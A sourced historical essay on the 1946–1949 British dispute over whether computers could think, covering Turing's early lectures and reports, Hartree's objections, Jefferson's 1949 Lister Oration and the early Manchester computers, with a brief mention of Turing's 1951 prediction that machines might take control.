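# The 1949 Manchester quarrel over thinking machines and Turing's 1951 warnings of machine takeover

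## The people, the computer and the two talks of 1951

Alan Turing, the English mathematician whose theory of computation underlies the modern computer, said in two talks in 1951 that machines might come to think better than people do. In "Can Digital Computers Think?", broadcast on the BBC's Third Programme, a radio service for serious music, literature and talks, he said that even if people kept such machines under control, the human species would "feel greatly humbled". He told the '51 Society in Manchester, in a talk called "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", that once machines could think, they would at some stage take control.

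In 1949 Turing argued in public with colleagues at the University of Manchester. Geoffrey Jefferson, the university's professor of neurosurgery, denied in a London lecture on 9 June that a machine could have a mind. Turing's reply appeared in The Times on 11 June. The debate continued in October in the university's philosophy department, where the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi opened with an argument from mathematical logic. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, argues that these exchanges led Turing to write his 1950 paper, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". The case for tracing his 1951 warnings to the same exchanges is weaker, because Turing believed in thinking machines well before June 1949, and his colleagues mostly disputed whether a machine could think, not what would happen to people if it did.

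### The participants

In June 1949 Turing was thirty-six and had been a Reader, the rank below professor, in Manchester's mathematics department since the previous autumn. He was known for a 1936 paper in mathematical logic. His work on the German Enigma cipher at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, was still secret, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* counts among his handicaps after the war. He had then designed a computer, the ACE, for the National Physical Laboratory, but resigned in 1948 when he lost hope that the laboratory would build it. At Manchester a Royal Society grant paid his salary, and he had the title of deputy director of the society's Computing Machine Laboratory. His biographer Andrew Hodges, in The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The World's First Working Universal Turing Machine*, says that Turing could not direct anything;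 he organised the programming, and the engineers went their own way. Jefferson and Polanyi were already Fellows of the Royal Society, which did not elect Turing until 1951.

Max Newman, the professor of pure mathematics, had brought Turing to Manchester. In 1935 Turing had attended Newman's lectures at Cambridge, where he learned of the problem he solved a year later. Both men had worked at Bletchley Park, where Newman organised the use of Colossus, an electronic codebreaking machine. Newman had won £35,000 from the Royal Society for a computer at Manchester, which he wanted for problems in pure mathematics such as the four-colour theorem about maps. Turing was speaking for himself when he told The Times that the research aimed to find out whether a machine could think. Hodges points out in the Scrapbook's *The Turing Test, 1950* that this was not part of the laboratory's official purpose.

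Jefferson was sixty-three and had spent his career treating injured and diseased brains. In 1918 he took charge of the head wounds at a military hospital in Boulogne. After the war he worked in Boston under the American neurosurgeon Harvey Cushing, and in 1926 he became the Manchester Royal Infirmary's first neurosurgeon, with four beds. The university gave him a personal chair in 1939, the first in neurosurgery in Britain, according to the Geoffrey Jefferson Brain Research Centre's *Who was Sir Geoffrey Jefferson?* (2022). According to the Royal College of Surgeons of England's obituary, *Jefferson, Sir Geoffrey* (2014), he was a professor by 1934 and a knight by 1943. The Congress of Neurological Surgeons' *Sir Geoffrey Jefferson* also gives 1939 for the chair and puts the knighthood in 1950, so the 1943 date may be a confusion with the CBE, a lesser honour he received that year. His knowledge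 of the brain came from surgery, and the obituary notes that his election to the Royal Society in 1947 was a rare distinction for a man who had done no experimental research.

Polanyi, a Hungarian of fifty-eight, had directed a chemical institute in Berlin and left for Manchester in 1933 as the danger to Jewish scholars grew. He held the chair of physical chemistry until 1948, when he became professor of social studies, according to the Gifford Lectures' *Michael Polanyi*. He was an established scientist who had only just made philosophy his main occupation, and one of its main questions for him was what explicit rules can and cannot capture.

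Dorothy Emmet, the professor of philosophy, convened the October seminar. She taught at Manchester from 1938 and headed her department for over twenty years, according to the University of Manchester's *The Dorothy Emmet Lectures*. Wolfe Mays, a young lecturer there, attended and kept a copy of the notes. Jefferson and J. Z. Young both contributed physiology. Young, a zoologist who studied nervous systems and was professor of anatomy at University College London, told the seminar about experiments on frogs and on the memory of the octopus.

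### The Manchester computers

The idea behind the machine they argued about goes back to Turing's 1936 paper. He imagined a device with a paper tape marked off in squares and a head that reads, erases or prints one symbol at a time. For each condition the device can be in and each symbol it can read, a table of rules fixes what it prints, whether it moves a square left or right, and which condition it enters next. One table makes the device print 1s for ever, and another makes it print the digits of π. Turing then showed how to write a table for a universal machine, which reads the table of any other such machine from its own tape and, given enough tape and time, does what that machine would do.

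This mattered a great deal to the quarrel. If a brain works by steps that some such machine could carry out, an ordinary computer with enough storage and the right program could match it, without anyone having to invent a new sort of device. Between them, Polanyi and Jefferson argued both that a brain does not work by such steps and that, even if a machine could imitate a brain, the imitation would not be thought.

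An electronic computer comes close to the universal machine when it holds its instructions in the same memory as its numbers, an arrangement called the stored program. The American ENIAC did not have this, so a new problem meant resetting switches and cables, which could take days. On a stored-program machine the operator only refills the memory. Because the instructions are stored as numbers, the machine can also do arithmetic on them and so change its own program as it runs. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) shows that the British pioneers disagreed about how much to make of this. The Cambridge physicist Douglas Hartree told listeners that such a machine still blindly carried out what a programmer had thought out for it. Three days later, Newman saw some justification for calling a machine's ability to change its own program an ability to learn from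 results.

The first working stored-program computer was the "Baby", which F. C. Williams, the professor of electrical engineering, and his assistant Tom Kilburn built to test a new kind of memory. They stored each binary digit, a 0 or a 1, as a spot of charge on the face of a cathode-ray tube, and circuits read and rewrote each spot before it faded. The Baby had seven instructions and ran its first program on 21 June 1948. Within days, according to the University of Manchester's *The Manchester Small Scale Experimental Machine*, it was looking for the highest proper factor of 2 to the power 18, or 262,144. The search took 52 minutes and about 2.1 million instructions. The answer is obviously half the number, but the engineers wanted to know whether the memory would hold.

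Two larger machines followed. The storage figures in the table, in binary digits, are the builders' own, from Williams and Kilburn (1951). The Baby's speed is calculated from its 52-minute run, and the other two speeds come from the University of Manchester's *The Ferranti Mark 1*.

| Machine | Working from | Electronic store | Magnetic drum | Time per instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby | June 1948 | 1,024 | none | about 1.5 milliseconds |
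| Prototype (Manchester Mark 1) | April 1949 | 5,120 | 40,960 | about 1.8 milliseconds |
| Ferranti Mark 1 | February 1951 | 10,240 | 150,000 | 1.2 milliseconds |

The prototype was the machine in use during the quarrel. Its electronic store had room for 1,024 characters, fewer than two hundred words, at the five binary digits per character that teleprinters of the time used. A sonnet, the example Jefferson picked that June, would have taken up about three-fifths of it. The drum held eight times as much, but in the summer of 1949 the operator had to stop the program and move material between the drum and the store's tubes by hand. The machine had no printer, so the operator entered numbers on a keyboard and read the results as spots on a screen. That summer it worked mainly on Mersenne numbers, which are one less than a power of two. It confirmed the ones already known to be prime and found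 no new ones. The University of Manchester's *The Manchester Mark 1* records that it ran for nine hours without an error on the night of 16 June, a week after Jefferson's lecture.

By October 1949, when the philosophers met, the engineers had put the drum under the program's control and attached a teleprinter. The prototype closed down in the summer of 1950, and its commercial successor, which the firm Ferranti built under a government contract, arrived in February 1951. Manchester therefore had no computer running when Turing's paper appeared in October 1950.

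In that paper Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would often be able to pass for a person in five minutes of typed conversation, and he put the storage needed at about a thousand million digits. That is more than twenty thousand times what the prototype held, tubes and drum together, and some six thousand times the capacity of the Ferranti machine as delivered. In the broadcast he put the minimum much lower, at a hundred times the size of the Manchester machine. Either way, he treated storage as a technical or financial problem. Speed worried him even less, since he thought existing machines might already be fast enough. But he admitted that nobody knew what program to write, even if there had been room to store it.

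Many people who compared brains with machines in these years did so for different reasons from Turing's. In 1948 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system measures the result of its action and uses the error to correct the next one. A thermostat does this with the heating, and a person does it when reaching for a glass. Wiener proposed to study nerves and control devices with the same mathematics, which encouraged people to build simple models of nervous activity and see how far the likeness went. Young told the October seminar that cybernetics worked by models of this sort, and Jefferson answered such talk by saying that many of the models were not worth making. Turing's argument did not depend on this likeness, because a universal machine can reproduce the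 behaviour of a device built quite differently. Showing that nerve cells are nothing like electronic valves would therefore not be enough to refute him.

### The surviving records

The public part of the quarrel was printed in The Times in June 1949 and in the British Medical Journal, which published Jefferson's whole lecture on 25 June. Turing gave his first reply to The Times, and it survives only as the newspaper quoted it. He spoke two weeks before the journal published the lecture, so he was almost certainly answering press reports.

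Turing later read the text and marked his copy in pencil. His papers at King's College, Cambridge, include that offprint of Jefferson's *The Mind of Mechanical Man* (1949). The same envelope contains a second piece by Jefferson, on Descartes and the location of the soul, from a journal of September 1949. If Jefferson gave Turing both together, he did so after the summer, which would fit Gonçalves's view that Turing read the lecture around Christmas.

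A five-page typescript records the October seminar, and Hodges reproduces it in *Discussion on the Mind and the Computing Machine* from the copy that Mays gave him. Its heading rightly calls it a rough draft. In the text that the philosopher Jack Copeland edited as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, by Turing and others, most speakers get a sentence or two in paraphrase, several are unnamed, and one name has a question mark. The notes are decent evidence of who raised which point, but poor evidence of anyone's wording. *Existence and Anthropology* (2010) reports that Polanyi's papers in Chicago include another copy, as well as the statement with which he opened the discussion.

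Much less evidence survives of a further evening in December. Jules Bogue, who ran the drugs division of the chemical company ICI, described it as "amusing" in a Christmas card to the American neurologist Warren McCulloch and listed those present as Turing, Williams, Newman, Polanyi, Jefferson, Young and himself. The passage, printed in Jonathan Swinton's *The Tale of Two Plaques*, contains nothing about what anyone said beyond a joke that a computer might have sorted out the arguments.

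Turing's side is better documented. *Intelligent Machinery*, the report he wrote for the National Physical Laboratory in 1948, survives as a typed draft with his corrections, so historians can check what he thought before Jefferson spoke. He also wrote about brains and machines in two letters to the computer scientist Beatrice Worsley in June 1951, within weeks of the broadcast. The BBC recorded the broadcast on disc, but the disc is lost, and nobody has found any other recording of his voice. His annotated typescript survives, as does a transcript that BBC clerks made from the disc. The Manchester talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, survives in three typescripts. The archive dates it only to "c. 1951", so he may have given it before or after the broadcast.

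## What Turing and his critics had said by the spring of 1949

People had been arguing for two and a half years about whether a computer should be called a brain when Jefferson joined the argument in June 1949. By then Turing had told a newspaper, a society of mathematicians and his employers that machines might come to show intelligence, and he had written about how badly people would take it. Any claim that the 1949 quarrel shaped his 1951 warnings has to take these earlier statements into account.

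### The "electronic brain" dispute of 1946

On 31 October 1946 Lord Mountbatten, an admiral and radio specialist, spoke to the British Institution of Radio Engineers as its president. The New Zealand newspaper Press, in *An "Electronic Brain"* (1946), reported him as saying that an existing machine took four seconds to calculate a missile trajectory that would take a mathematician ten days. He said engineers were now designing machines that would exercise choice and judgment, which only people had done until then, and that one of them could even play chess. He called this a "revolution of the mind" and told scientists to stop disclaiming responsibility for the results of their inventions.

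The Times carried the speech the next day, and the phrase "electronic brain" caught on. The newspapers were only partly to blame. Sir Charles Darwin, grandson of the naturalist and director of the National Physical Laboratory, wrote to The Times on 13 November that the laboratory had "fully informed" Mountbatten about the ACE. Gonçalves (2020), in *Machines will think*, points out that Mountbatten's remark about chess closely matches one in Turing's 1945 design report. Turing had written there that the ACE could easily play a rather bad game, and could probably play a very good one if its users let it show intelligence at the risk of occasional serious mistakes. He had also told Donald Bayley, a wartime colleague, that he was going to build "a brain".

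Darwin himself made the comparison on the BBC on 9 November, saying that the ACE would correspond to "a rather higher level of the brain" than the American machines did. He meant only that the machine would be able to take one course if a result was greater than 7, say, and another if it was not.

Douglas Hartree, the Cambridge physicist, objected to the term "electronic brain" in a letter to The Times on 7 November. He said it would lead the layman to believe that such equipment could think for itself, when the designer and the operator had to do all the thinking beforehand. Hartree supported the new machines. He had programmed the ENIAC himself that summer, and when the Royal Society asked him and Darwin whether to pay for Newman's computer at Manchester, he recommended the grant and Darwin opposed it. He repeated his objection in a BBC talk on 11 December, which Jones (2016) describes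 in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*. In the talk he allowed the machine "a limited amount of judgement", because it could test a result and choose its next step accordingly. But he said a person had to work out every possible course in advance, so the judgement was really that person's.

On the day his letter appeared, The Daily Telegraph printed interviews with Hartree, Turing and John Womersley, the head of the laboratory's mathematics division, under the headline "'ACE' will speed jet flying". Hartree marvelled at the machine's speed, which he compared to travelling from London to Cambridge in five seconds, and said that nobody could conceive how it would affect civilisation. He also said that it would always demand a great deal of thought from its operator, and he rejected the idea that it could completely replace the human brain. He told the paper that the fashion of the last twenty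 years for decrying human reason was a path that "leads straight to Nazism".

As quoted, Hartree's remark is an assertion without an argument. He may have meant that people who credit a calculator with reason will come to value their own reason less, and that this leaves them vulnerable to a dictator. The first step is doubtful, at least as a charge against Turing, who valued human reasoning enough to want to reproduce it. Gonçalves, in *Can machines think?*, finds no sign that Turing paid attention to the remark. The remark does show that a political objection to thinking machines was in print well before Jefferson raised his own in 1949.

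In the Telegraph article, Turing predicted that people might be able to ask the machine a question as easily as they would ask another person, "possibly in 30 years". A day later he spoke to his local paper, the Surrey Comet. Hodges reproduces part of its report on "Britain's new electronic brain" in *Alan Turing's Electronic Brain*, in The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook. Asked about Mountbatten's chess-playing machine, Turing said an average game was a long way off. When the reporter suggested that chess called for judgment as well as memory, Turing agreed that this was a matter for philosophers, but thought an experiment might settle it in about a hundred years.

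The two figures were answers to different questions, although Gonçalves treats the second as the first prediction extended from thirty years to a hundred. Neither is much of a guide to what Turing expected. Three months later, Turing told an audience of mathematicians that it would probably be quite easy to program the ACE to beat an average chess player.

Hartree's protest had little effect on the press. In January 1947 a London reporter was still writing about a £125,000 "electronic brain", and listed Hartree among the four scientists working on it. The story appeared in New Zealand as *Machine with a Memory*.

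### Learning as a reply

Turing's first known reply to the view that a computer can only do what it is told is in a letter, probably written in November 1946, to W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist who was trying to build models of the brain. Turing told Ashby that he cared more about modelling the action of the brain than about practical computing, although the laboratory was not paying him to model the brain. He granted that people would at first use the ACE in "an entirely disciplined manner", and that a machine used in this way would have no originality, a point on which he and Hartree agreed.

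But he added that the machine's construction did not oblige anyone to use it that way. Because it was a universal machine, it could try out variations in its behaviour and keep or reject them. A brain might learn by growing new connections between its nerve cells, and the ACE could hold a description of such a brain in its memory and alter the description as it went along, without any change to its own wiring.

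Gonçalves argues that Hartree helped push Turing towards machine learning, because he finds no mention of it in anything Turing wrote or said before the interviews of November 1946. The dates are consistent with this, but Turing's letter to Ashby gives at least as much reason to credit Ashby. Turing wrote that the machine could vary its behaviour "in the manner you describe", and that he had been hoping to make it do this. Hartree's objection may have shown Turing how to use the idea in an argument, rather than given him the idea.

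### The lecture of February 1947

Turing gave the reply in a lecture on the ACE to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947. Copeland (2004) prints the text in *The Essential Turing* and calls it the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence. Most of the lecture deals with memory, binary arithmetic and punched cards. Towards the end, Turing guessed how such machines would affect mathematics and the people who worked with them.

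Turing expected the ACE to do the work of about 10,000 computers, a word that still meant people who calculated for a living. He divided its staff into "its masters and its servants": the masters would write its programs, which he called instruction tables, while the servants would feed it cards, repair it and collect its data. In time the machine would take over both kinds of work. Mechanical limbs and sense organs would replace the servants. For example, a device that could follow a curve would replace the girls who read off values and punched them on cards. The masters would be replaced because, once any technique becomes routine, someone can write instructions that let the machine apply it unaided.

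Turing thought the masters might refuse to let this happen because they did not want their jobs "stolen from them". In that case, he said, they would surround their work with mystery and make excuses, "couched in well chosen gibberish", whenever anyone made a dangerous suggestion. He called such a reaction "a very real danger".

In 1947 Turing meant by that last phrase that the experts were the danger, though readers who know his talks of 1951 may think he meant the machines. He feared that the experts would obstruct the machines, and he gave no hint that it would be bad if machines replaced them. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) reads the passage as satire on intellectuals who guard their power, and argues that Turing made the same case every year from 1947 to 1951. The passage surely is satire, but its target is narrower, since the masters were the people who programmed the ACE, and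 Turing was their chief in February 1947.

He then turned to the objection that computers can only do what people instruct them to do. He agreed that this described current practice. The builders intended to treat the machines "as slaves", giving them only jobs that somebody had thought out in detail, so that the user always understood in principle what was going on. But he asked whether people always had to use them that way.

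Turing imagined a machine whose starting instructions could change themselves if good reason arose. After it had run for a while, the instructions might have changed beyond recognition, yet the machine might still be doing worthwhile calculations. It might even be getting the results its makers wanted by a much more efficient method. Nobody would have foreseen this progress when they put the first instructions in. Turing compared the machine to a pupil who learns a great deal from a teacher and then adds "much more by his own work". He felt that anyone who saw a machine do this would have to call it intelligent.

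So Turing accepted that a machine only ever follows its instructions, but rejected the inference people drew from this. The machine may still do things that the person who wrote the instructions never thought of. That is a good answer to anyone who holds that stored instructions logically rule out novelty. It is a weaker answer to someone who doubts that the novelty would be worth having, because it depends on the condition "if good reason arose", and Turing did not explain how the machine would recognise a good reason. He said he wanted a machine that could learn from experience, and that the power to alter its own instructions provided the mechanism but was not enough by itself.

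Turing put the capacity of the human brain at about ten thousand million binary digits, most of them probably used for visual impressions and other wasteful purposes. He hoped that a few million would be enough for real progress in a limited field such as chess. The Manchester prototype of 1949 would hold about 46,000. Winning at chess would not by itself impress him. Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories had told him of winning games by rule of thumb, and Turing remarked that Shannon had not mentioned how good the opponents were.

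The lecture ends with an objection from mathematical logic. Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church had independently shown in 1936 that, for certain formal systems, no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable and unprovable. A machine built for this purpose must therefore fail to answer for some formulas. A mathematician faced with one of these formulas can look for new methods of proof and so, according to the objection, should eventually reach a decision.

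Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine. He said its makers could have it sometimes give a wrong answer instead of no answer. Mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, and their colleagues forgive them and let them try again. "If a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", he said, and the theorems had no bearing on how intelligent a fallible machine might be. He added that mathematicians are trained by other people for years, so the machine too should have contact with human beings and a chance to adapt to their standards.

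This shows only that the theorems do not rule out a fallible machine equalling a mathematician, which was all Turing needed. When Polanyi opened the Manchester seminar with a similar objection in October 1949, Turing had had his reply ready for more than two and a half years.

### The objections in the 1948 report

By mid-1947 the slow progress on building the ACE had disheartened Turing, and he asked for a year away in Cambridge. Darwin explained in a letter that July that the laboratory had so far planned the machine for work like that of the lower parts of the brain. Turing wanted to see how much of the higher parts' work it could do, including whether it could learn by experience. He wrote the 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery" as a result, which Copeland calls the first manifesto of artificial intelligence. Darwin called it a "schoolboy's essay" and thought it unfit for publication.

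Turing began his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery" with five reasons why people assumed that machinery could not show intelligence. The first was an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have any rivals in intellectual power. He thought this was as common among intellectual people as among others, since they had more to lose. He added that those who admitted the possibility all agreed it would be very disagreeable if it happened. He compared it to the prospect of another animal species superseding us, which he considered almost as disagreeable and, in theory, indisputably possible. He used the comparison again in his 1951 broadcast.

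The second reason was a religious belief that any attempt to build such machines was "a sort of Promethean irreverence". In Greek myth, Prometheus stole fire from the gods and gave it to mankind. On this view, the maker of a thinking machine likewise takes a power that belongs to God. Turing did not name anyone who held this belief.

He called both arguments "purely emotional" and said they did not really need refuting. He thought anyone who tried would find little to say that could hope to prevail, though actually building the machines would probably have some effect. Until then, people influenced by such arguments were bound to feel uneasy about the whole project. But he could not ignore the arguments altogether, because he regarded the idea of intelligence as itself emotional rather than mathematical. By this he meant that whether we call something intelligent depends partly on us, and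 on how well we understand what it is doing.

Calling Turing's first objection emotional is a fair reply to people who say that thinking machines are impossible, since not wanting a rival is no evidence that there cannot be one. But the objection also includes the claim that people would find such machines very disagreeable, and calling it emotional doesn't answer that claim. Turing did not dispute the claim. He reported that everyone who took the possibility seriously agreed on it, and moved on to the objections he thought he could refute. He had put the worry on paper a year before Jefferson spoke, in a document that hardly anyone outside the laboratory had read.

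The other three reasons were intellectual. People knew only the very limited machinery in use up to about 1940, so they assumed that all machines could do only simple, repetitive jobs. Turing answered that the new electronic machines could already carry out immense numbers of operations without repeating themselves. He answered the argument from logic as he had in 1947, by saying that intelligence does not require freedom from mistakes. The last objection was a form of Hartree's, that any intelligence in a machine merely reflects its creator's. Turing thought this was like crediting a teacher with his pupil's discoveries. A teacher can be pleased that his methods worked, and may have foreseen in broad outline what the pupil would do, but he has no claim to results he never taught.

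By now he also had a better account of how a machine might select which changes to keep. He suggested that a baby's cortex, the outer layer of the brain, begins as an unorganised machine and is organised by training. He sketched an artificial counterpart with two extra inputs, for pleasure and pain. Where its instructions left open what to do, the machine would choose at random and record the choice provisionally. A pain signal would cancel the provisional entries, and a pleasure signal would make them permanent. The teacher would thus supply the "good reason" that the lecture had left unexplained. This weakened the objection that the programmer must think everything out in advance, though the scheme was still only on paper.

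The report's one passage about physical danger is a joke. Turing suggested that the surest way to make a thinking machine might be to replace a man part by part with cameras, microphones, wheels and an electronic brain. The machine would have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself, and "the danger to the ordinary citizen would be serious". He gave up this plan as too slow and impracticable, and proposed a brain without a body, which could work at games, languages, codes and mathematics. He feared that the roaming machine would cause accidents, but he did not suggest, in the lecture or in the report, that machines would rule people.

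### Hartree and Ada Lovelace

Hartree set out his objection at greater length in *Calculating Instruments and Machines*, a book that grew out of his lectures at the University of Illinois in the autumn of 1948. He dated the preface May 1949, and the book came out around June. Looking back on his letter to The Times, he wrote that the machine could only follow its instructions exactly, even when they involved what he called the faculty of "judgment". He had since found that Ada Lovelace had made the point over a hundred years earlier.

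Lovelace had written that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Hartree praised her for putting the matter so firmly and concisely.

He was quoting only part of Lovelace's view. *Lovelace and Babbage and the creation of the 1843 notes* records that in the same Notes she insisted the engine did not belong with mere "calculating machines", because it could combine general symbols in unlimited variety. Her idea of what such a machine was for was broader than the one Hartree offered in his 1946 talk, where its only role was to do existing calculations faster and to make impossibly long ones feasible. Her sentence about orders also allows for a machine that learns, if we know how to order it to, and she did not address what such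 a machine might go on to do.

Hartree wrote that none of this ruled out electronic equipment that would "think for itself". He suggested that it might be given something like a conditioned reflex, the trained response that the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov had produced in dogs, and that this could serve as a basis for learning. He called it "a stimulating and exciting question" whether this was possible even in principle. He claimed only that the machines built or planned at the time of his protest did not seem to have this property.

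Gonçalves takes this concession as partly an answer to Turing's 1947 lecture, and says Hartree may also have had Wiener's *Cybernetics* in mind. Wiener had visited Turing in the spring of 1947 and cited his work in the book, which appeared in October 1948. He too held that machines could learn. Wiener seems the more likely prompt, since his book was on sale and widely discussed. The concession meant that Hartree and Turing differed little in principle. Both thought that existing machines did only what somebody had planned, and that a learning machine might be different. They disagreed about how soon to expect one, and about whether it was responsible to use the word "brain" in public in the meantime. Turing began to mention Lovelace by name only after Hartree's book appeared, and he answered her and Hartree together in his 1950 paper.

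## Jefferson's Lister Oration, 9 June 1949

Jefferson gave his lecture in London, to the Royal College of Surgeons of England, which had awarded him its Lister Medal for 1948. The medal commemorates Joseph Lister, the surgeon who introduced antiseptics to surgery. Some later accounts put the lecture in Manchester, where Jefferson worked. The web page *Neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson Discusses the Differences between Computers and the Human Brain*, for example, illustrates it with a map of that city. The British Medical Journal printed the lecture over six pages under the title "The Mind of Mechanical Man".

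Jefferson did not mention Turing. He may have known of Turing's ideas, as Gonçalves suggests, since Wiener refers to Turing several times in *Cybernetics*, one of Jefferson's sources. But Jefferson was arguing against the general claim that electronic machines work much as the nervous system does, and against some people's conclusion that such machines could therefore think. He later called the lecture "a protest against jumping to conclusions".

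Much of what Jefferson said about speech and animals concerns behaviour, so an engineer could refute it by building a machine that behaved the right way. His best-known demand, for a sonnet that came from real emotion, also concerns inner experience, which nobody can observe from outside. His warning about politics and religion concerns the effects of believing in thinking machines, which might be bad even if the belief were true.

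### The physicists' invitation

Jefferson began by cautioning his own profession. He said that people's wish to understand exactly how brain and mind are related was the best example of their wanting knowledge far beyond what science had discovered. Surgeons might now feel that they were "being pushed, gently not roughly pushed" into accepting a great likeness between electronic machines and the nervous system. The pressure came from outside medicine, where some of the physicists, engineers and mathematicians who had built the machines were now explaining the brain to surgeons.

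Jefferson thanked Williams, his colleague at Manchester, for helping him describe the machines. He said he had also drawn on Wiener's "entertaining book", a phrase Gonçalves takes as a sign that Jefferson kept his distance from the book. He said most of the machines' builders claimed only an analogy between machine and brain, and Williams did not claim even that. Jefferson worried instead that less well informed people would "go to great lengths of fantasy".

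Jefferson was right about Williams. Geoff Tootill, an engineer who helped build the Baby, told Copeland that he, Williams and Kilburn disliked the term "memory" because it encouraged people to imagine machines that think. But Turing, who programmed the same group's machines, had already gone well beyond analogy. Jefferson could easily have missed this, since Turing had done it mainly in a private letter, an unpublished report and a lecture to mathematicians. So Jefferson seems to have based his picture of the builders on the most cautious of them and looked for the fantasists outside the laboratory.

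None of this counts for much against thinking machines. Physicists can be right about the brain and surgeons about computers, and Jefferson himself was talking about computers at second hand. But he was right that anyone who says brains work like computers has to show it in brains. In 1949 nobody could trace even a simple thought through the nerve cells that produced it. Only physiologists could meet that objection, by explaining one mental ability after another. A better computer would not help, because it would only show what machines can do.

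### Descartes's parrot and the leap to speech

Jefferson took his first substantial argument from René Descartes, the French philosopher, who in 1637 had described two ways of telling a machine from a person. Descartes pointed out that a parrot repeats only a fragment of what people have taught it and never uses words to express thoughts of its own. He held that we could not tell a machine that looked like a monkey from a real one, because a monkey has no reasoning soul either. But we could detect a machine that looked like a man, first because it could not use words as we do to declare our thoughts. Second, it might do some things better than we can, but it would fail at others because each of its mechanisms served one particular action.

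Descartes could imagine such a machine asking what you wanted if you touched it in one place and crying out in pain if you touched it in another. But he thought it "morally impossible", an old phrase for impossible in practice, for a machine to have enough variety in it to reply sensibly to everything people might say in its presence.

Jefferson accepted the two tests but rejected the explanation behind them. Descartes had supposed that an immaterial soul acted on the body through the pineal gland, a small organ deep in the brain. Jefferson doubted that anything supernatural was at work. He quoted the biologist T. H. Huxley, who had reluctantly concluded in 1870 that his own thoughts were "the expression of molecular changes in the matter of life". He also disagreed with Descartes about animals, saying that nobody should still hesitate to credit them with conscious mental processes.

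These two steps left Jefferson without a boundary between people and everything else, so he drew one at speech. He granted that a good deal of thinking goes on without words, since otherwise animals would have to have words too. But he held that conceptual thinking requires them, and he saw in this a "sudden and mysterious leap from the highest animal to man". He said Descartes should have put the soul in the speech areas of the brain's dominant hemisphere, not in the pineal gland.

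As a brain surgeon, Jefferson was well placed to check the claim that conceptual thought requires words. The claim would be false if patients who had lost their language after an injury could still reason about abstract matters. Even if true, it would count against machines only if they could not use words properly, and for that premise Jefferson relied on Descartes.

Descartes held his view because he thought a machine needs a separate mechanism for each thing it does. Gonçalves points out that he was thinking of the water-driven figures in Renaissance gardens, which did work that way. The Manchester computer, however, could do a new job whenever someone gave it a new program. Jefferson knew this, and later in the lecture he explained that an operator could arrange the machine's facilities in any order by programming, without rebuilding anything. He did not notice, or at least did not say,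 that this removed Descartes's reason for thinking that no machine could have enough variety.

Jefferson relied instead on the objection that Hartree had been making since 1946. He said the machine could answer only the problems people gave it, by a method its operator had arranged beforehand, and he called this argument cogent. It is stronger than Descartes's because it allows for programs. Turing had already replied to it in 1947 by proposing a machine that could learn, but nothing in the lecture suggests that Jefferson had heard of the reply.

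Machines have since proved Descartes wrong about how they can behave. In April 2023 the website Artefacts of Writing tested ChatGPT, OpenAI's conversational program, on the sample questions from Turing's 1950 paper. The program got the chess problem wrong, but when asked whether Shakespeare could have compared his beloved to a winter's day, it replied that winter suggests coldness and death and would not suit the rest of the poem. Nobody had written that reply in advance, and the program could have discussed almost any other subject.

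Descartes would have had to conclude that the program thinks. In a 1649 letter quoted by Gonçalves, he called speech the only certain sign of thought hidden in a body. Anyone who wants to keep Descartes's test and still deny that machines think must add a further condition, as Jefferson did on his last page.

### Nerves, hormones and a mechanical tortoise

Much of the appeal of comparing brains to computers came from the fact that a nerve fibre either fires or stays silent, just as each valve in a digital computer works as a switch that is either on or off. Jefferson objected that the nerve impulse is chemical as well as electrical. As Gonçalves reads him, he also held that it depends on quantities that vary continuously, whereas a digital computer moves between distinct states.

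Jefferson was right about the physiology, and Turing would not have disputed it. In the 1948 report Turing had written that the brain was probably a continuous machine, though "very similar to much discrete machinery". They disagreed about whether this mattered. A digital computer can represent a continuous quantity to as many decimal places as its store allows, much as a table of logarithms does. Jefferson's objection succeeds only if thinking depends on differences too fine for any such approximation, or on some process in nerves that nobody could calculate. He offered no evidence of either. A computer simulation that reproduced the behaviour of real nerve tissue would count against the objection.

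The point about chemistry is stronger if it is about feeling. Just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet, a simulated nerve may feel nothing. Jefferson came close to this position in a BBC discussion of January 1952, when he told Turing that man is "essentially a chemical machine". On that view, people are machines too, but they can feel because of what they are made of. This is possible, but he would have had to explain what it is about chemical reactions that produces feeling and why electric currents could not do the same, and in 1949 he did neither.

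He then discussed hormones, the substances that glands release into the blood. He argued that the mechanics of nerves alone could not explain animals or people, "so coloured is thought by emotion". Sex hormones in particular, he said, caused peculiarities of behaviour that were "often as inexplicable as they are impressive". This was a fair criticism of people who modelled the brain as a wiring diagram, since a hormone can alter how a whole animal behaves without changing how its nerves connect.

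Jefferson's example was a toy tortoise, one of the small electrical animals that Grey Walter, a physiologist at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, was building to study how simple nervous systems might work. The Otago Daily Times relayed a London report about the tortoise in *American Brain Expert's Ingenious Toy Tortoise Has Human Fallibilities* (1948). It was said to dislike cold, damp and bright lights, to take fright easily, and to purr at visitors in silk stockings but run away from those in suits. Walter challenged anyone to tell whether it was alive "without prolonged observation".

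Jefferson described his tortoise in almost the same words, saying that it disliked bright lights, cold and damp, and feared loud noises. He spoke of it as something Walter had proposed, and he had probably read about it in a newspaper. The tortoises Walter exhibited at the Festival of Britain in 1951 were much simpler than the one in the report. According to Rettschlag's *Maschinenverhalten. Die kybernetischen Schildkröten von Grey Walter*, they were tin boxes on three wheels with only two artificial nerve cells each.

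Jefferson was willing to assume the toy worked as advertised. In favourable conditions it might look so lifelike that a good demonstrator could get credulous people to exclaim "This is indeed a tortoise". But he imagined that another tortoise would soon find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate".

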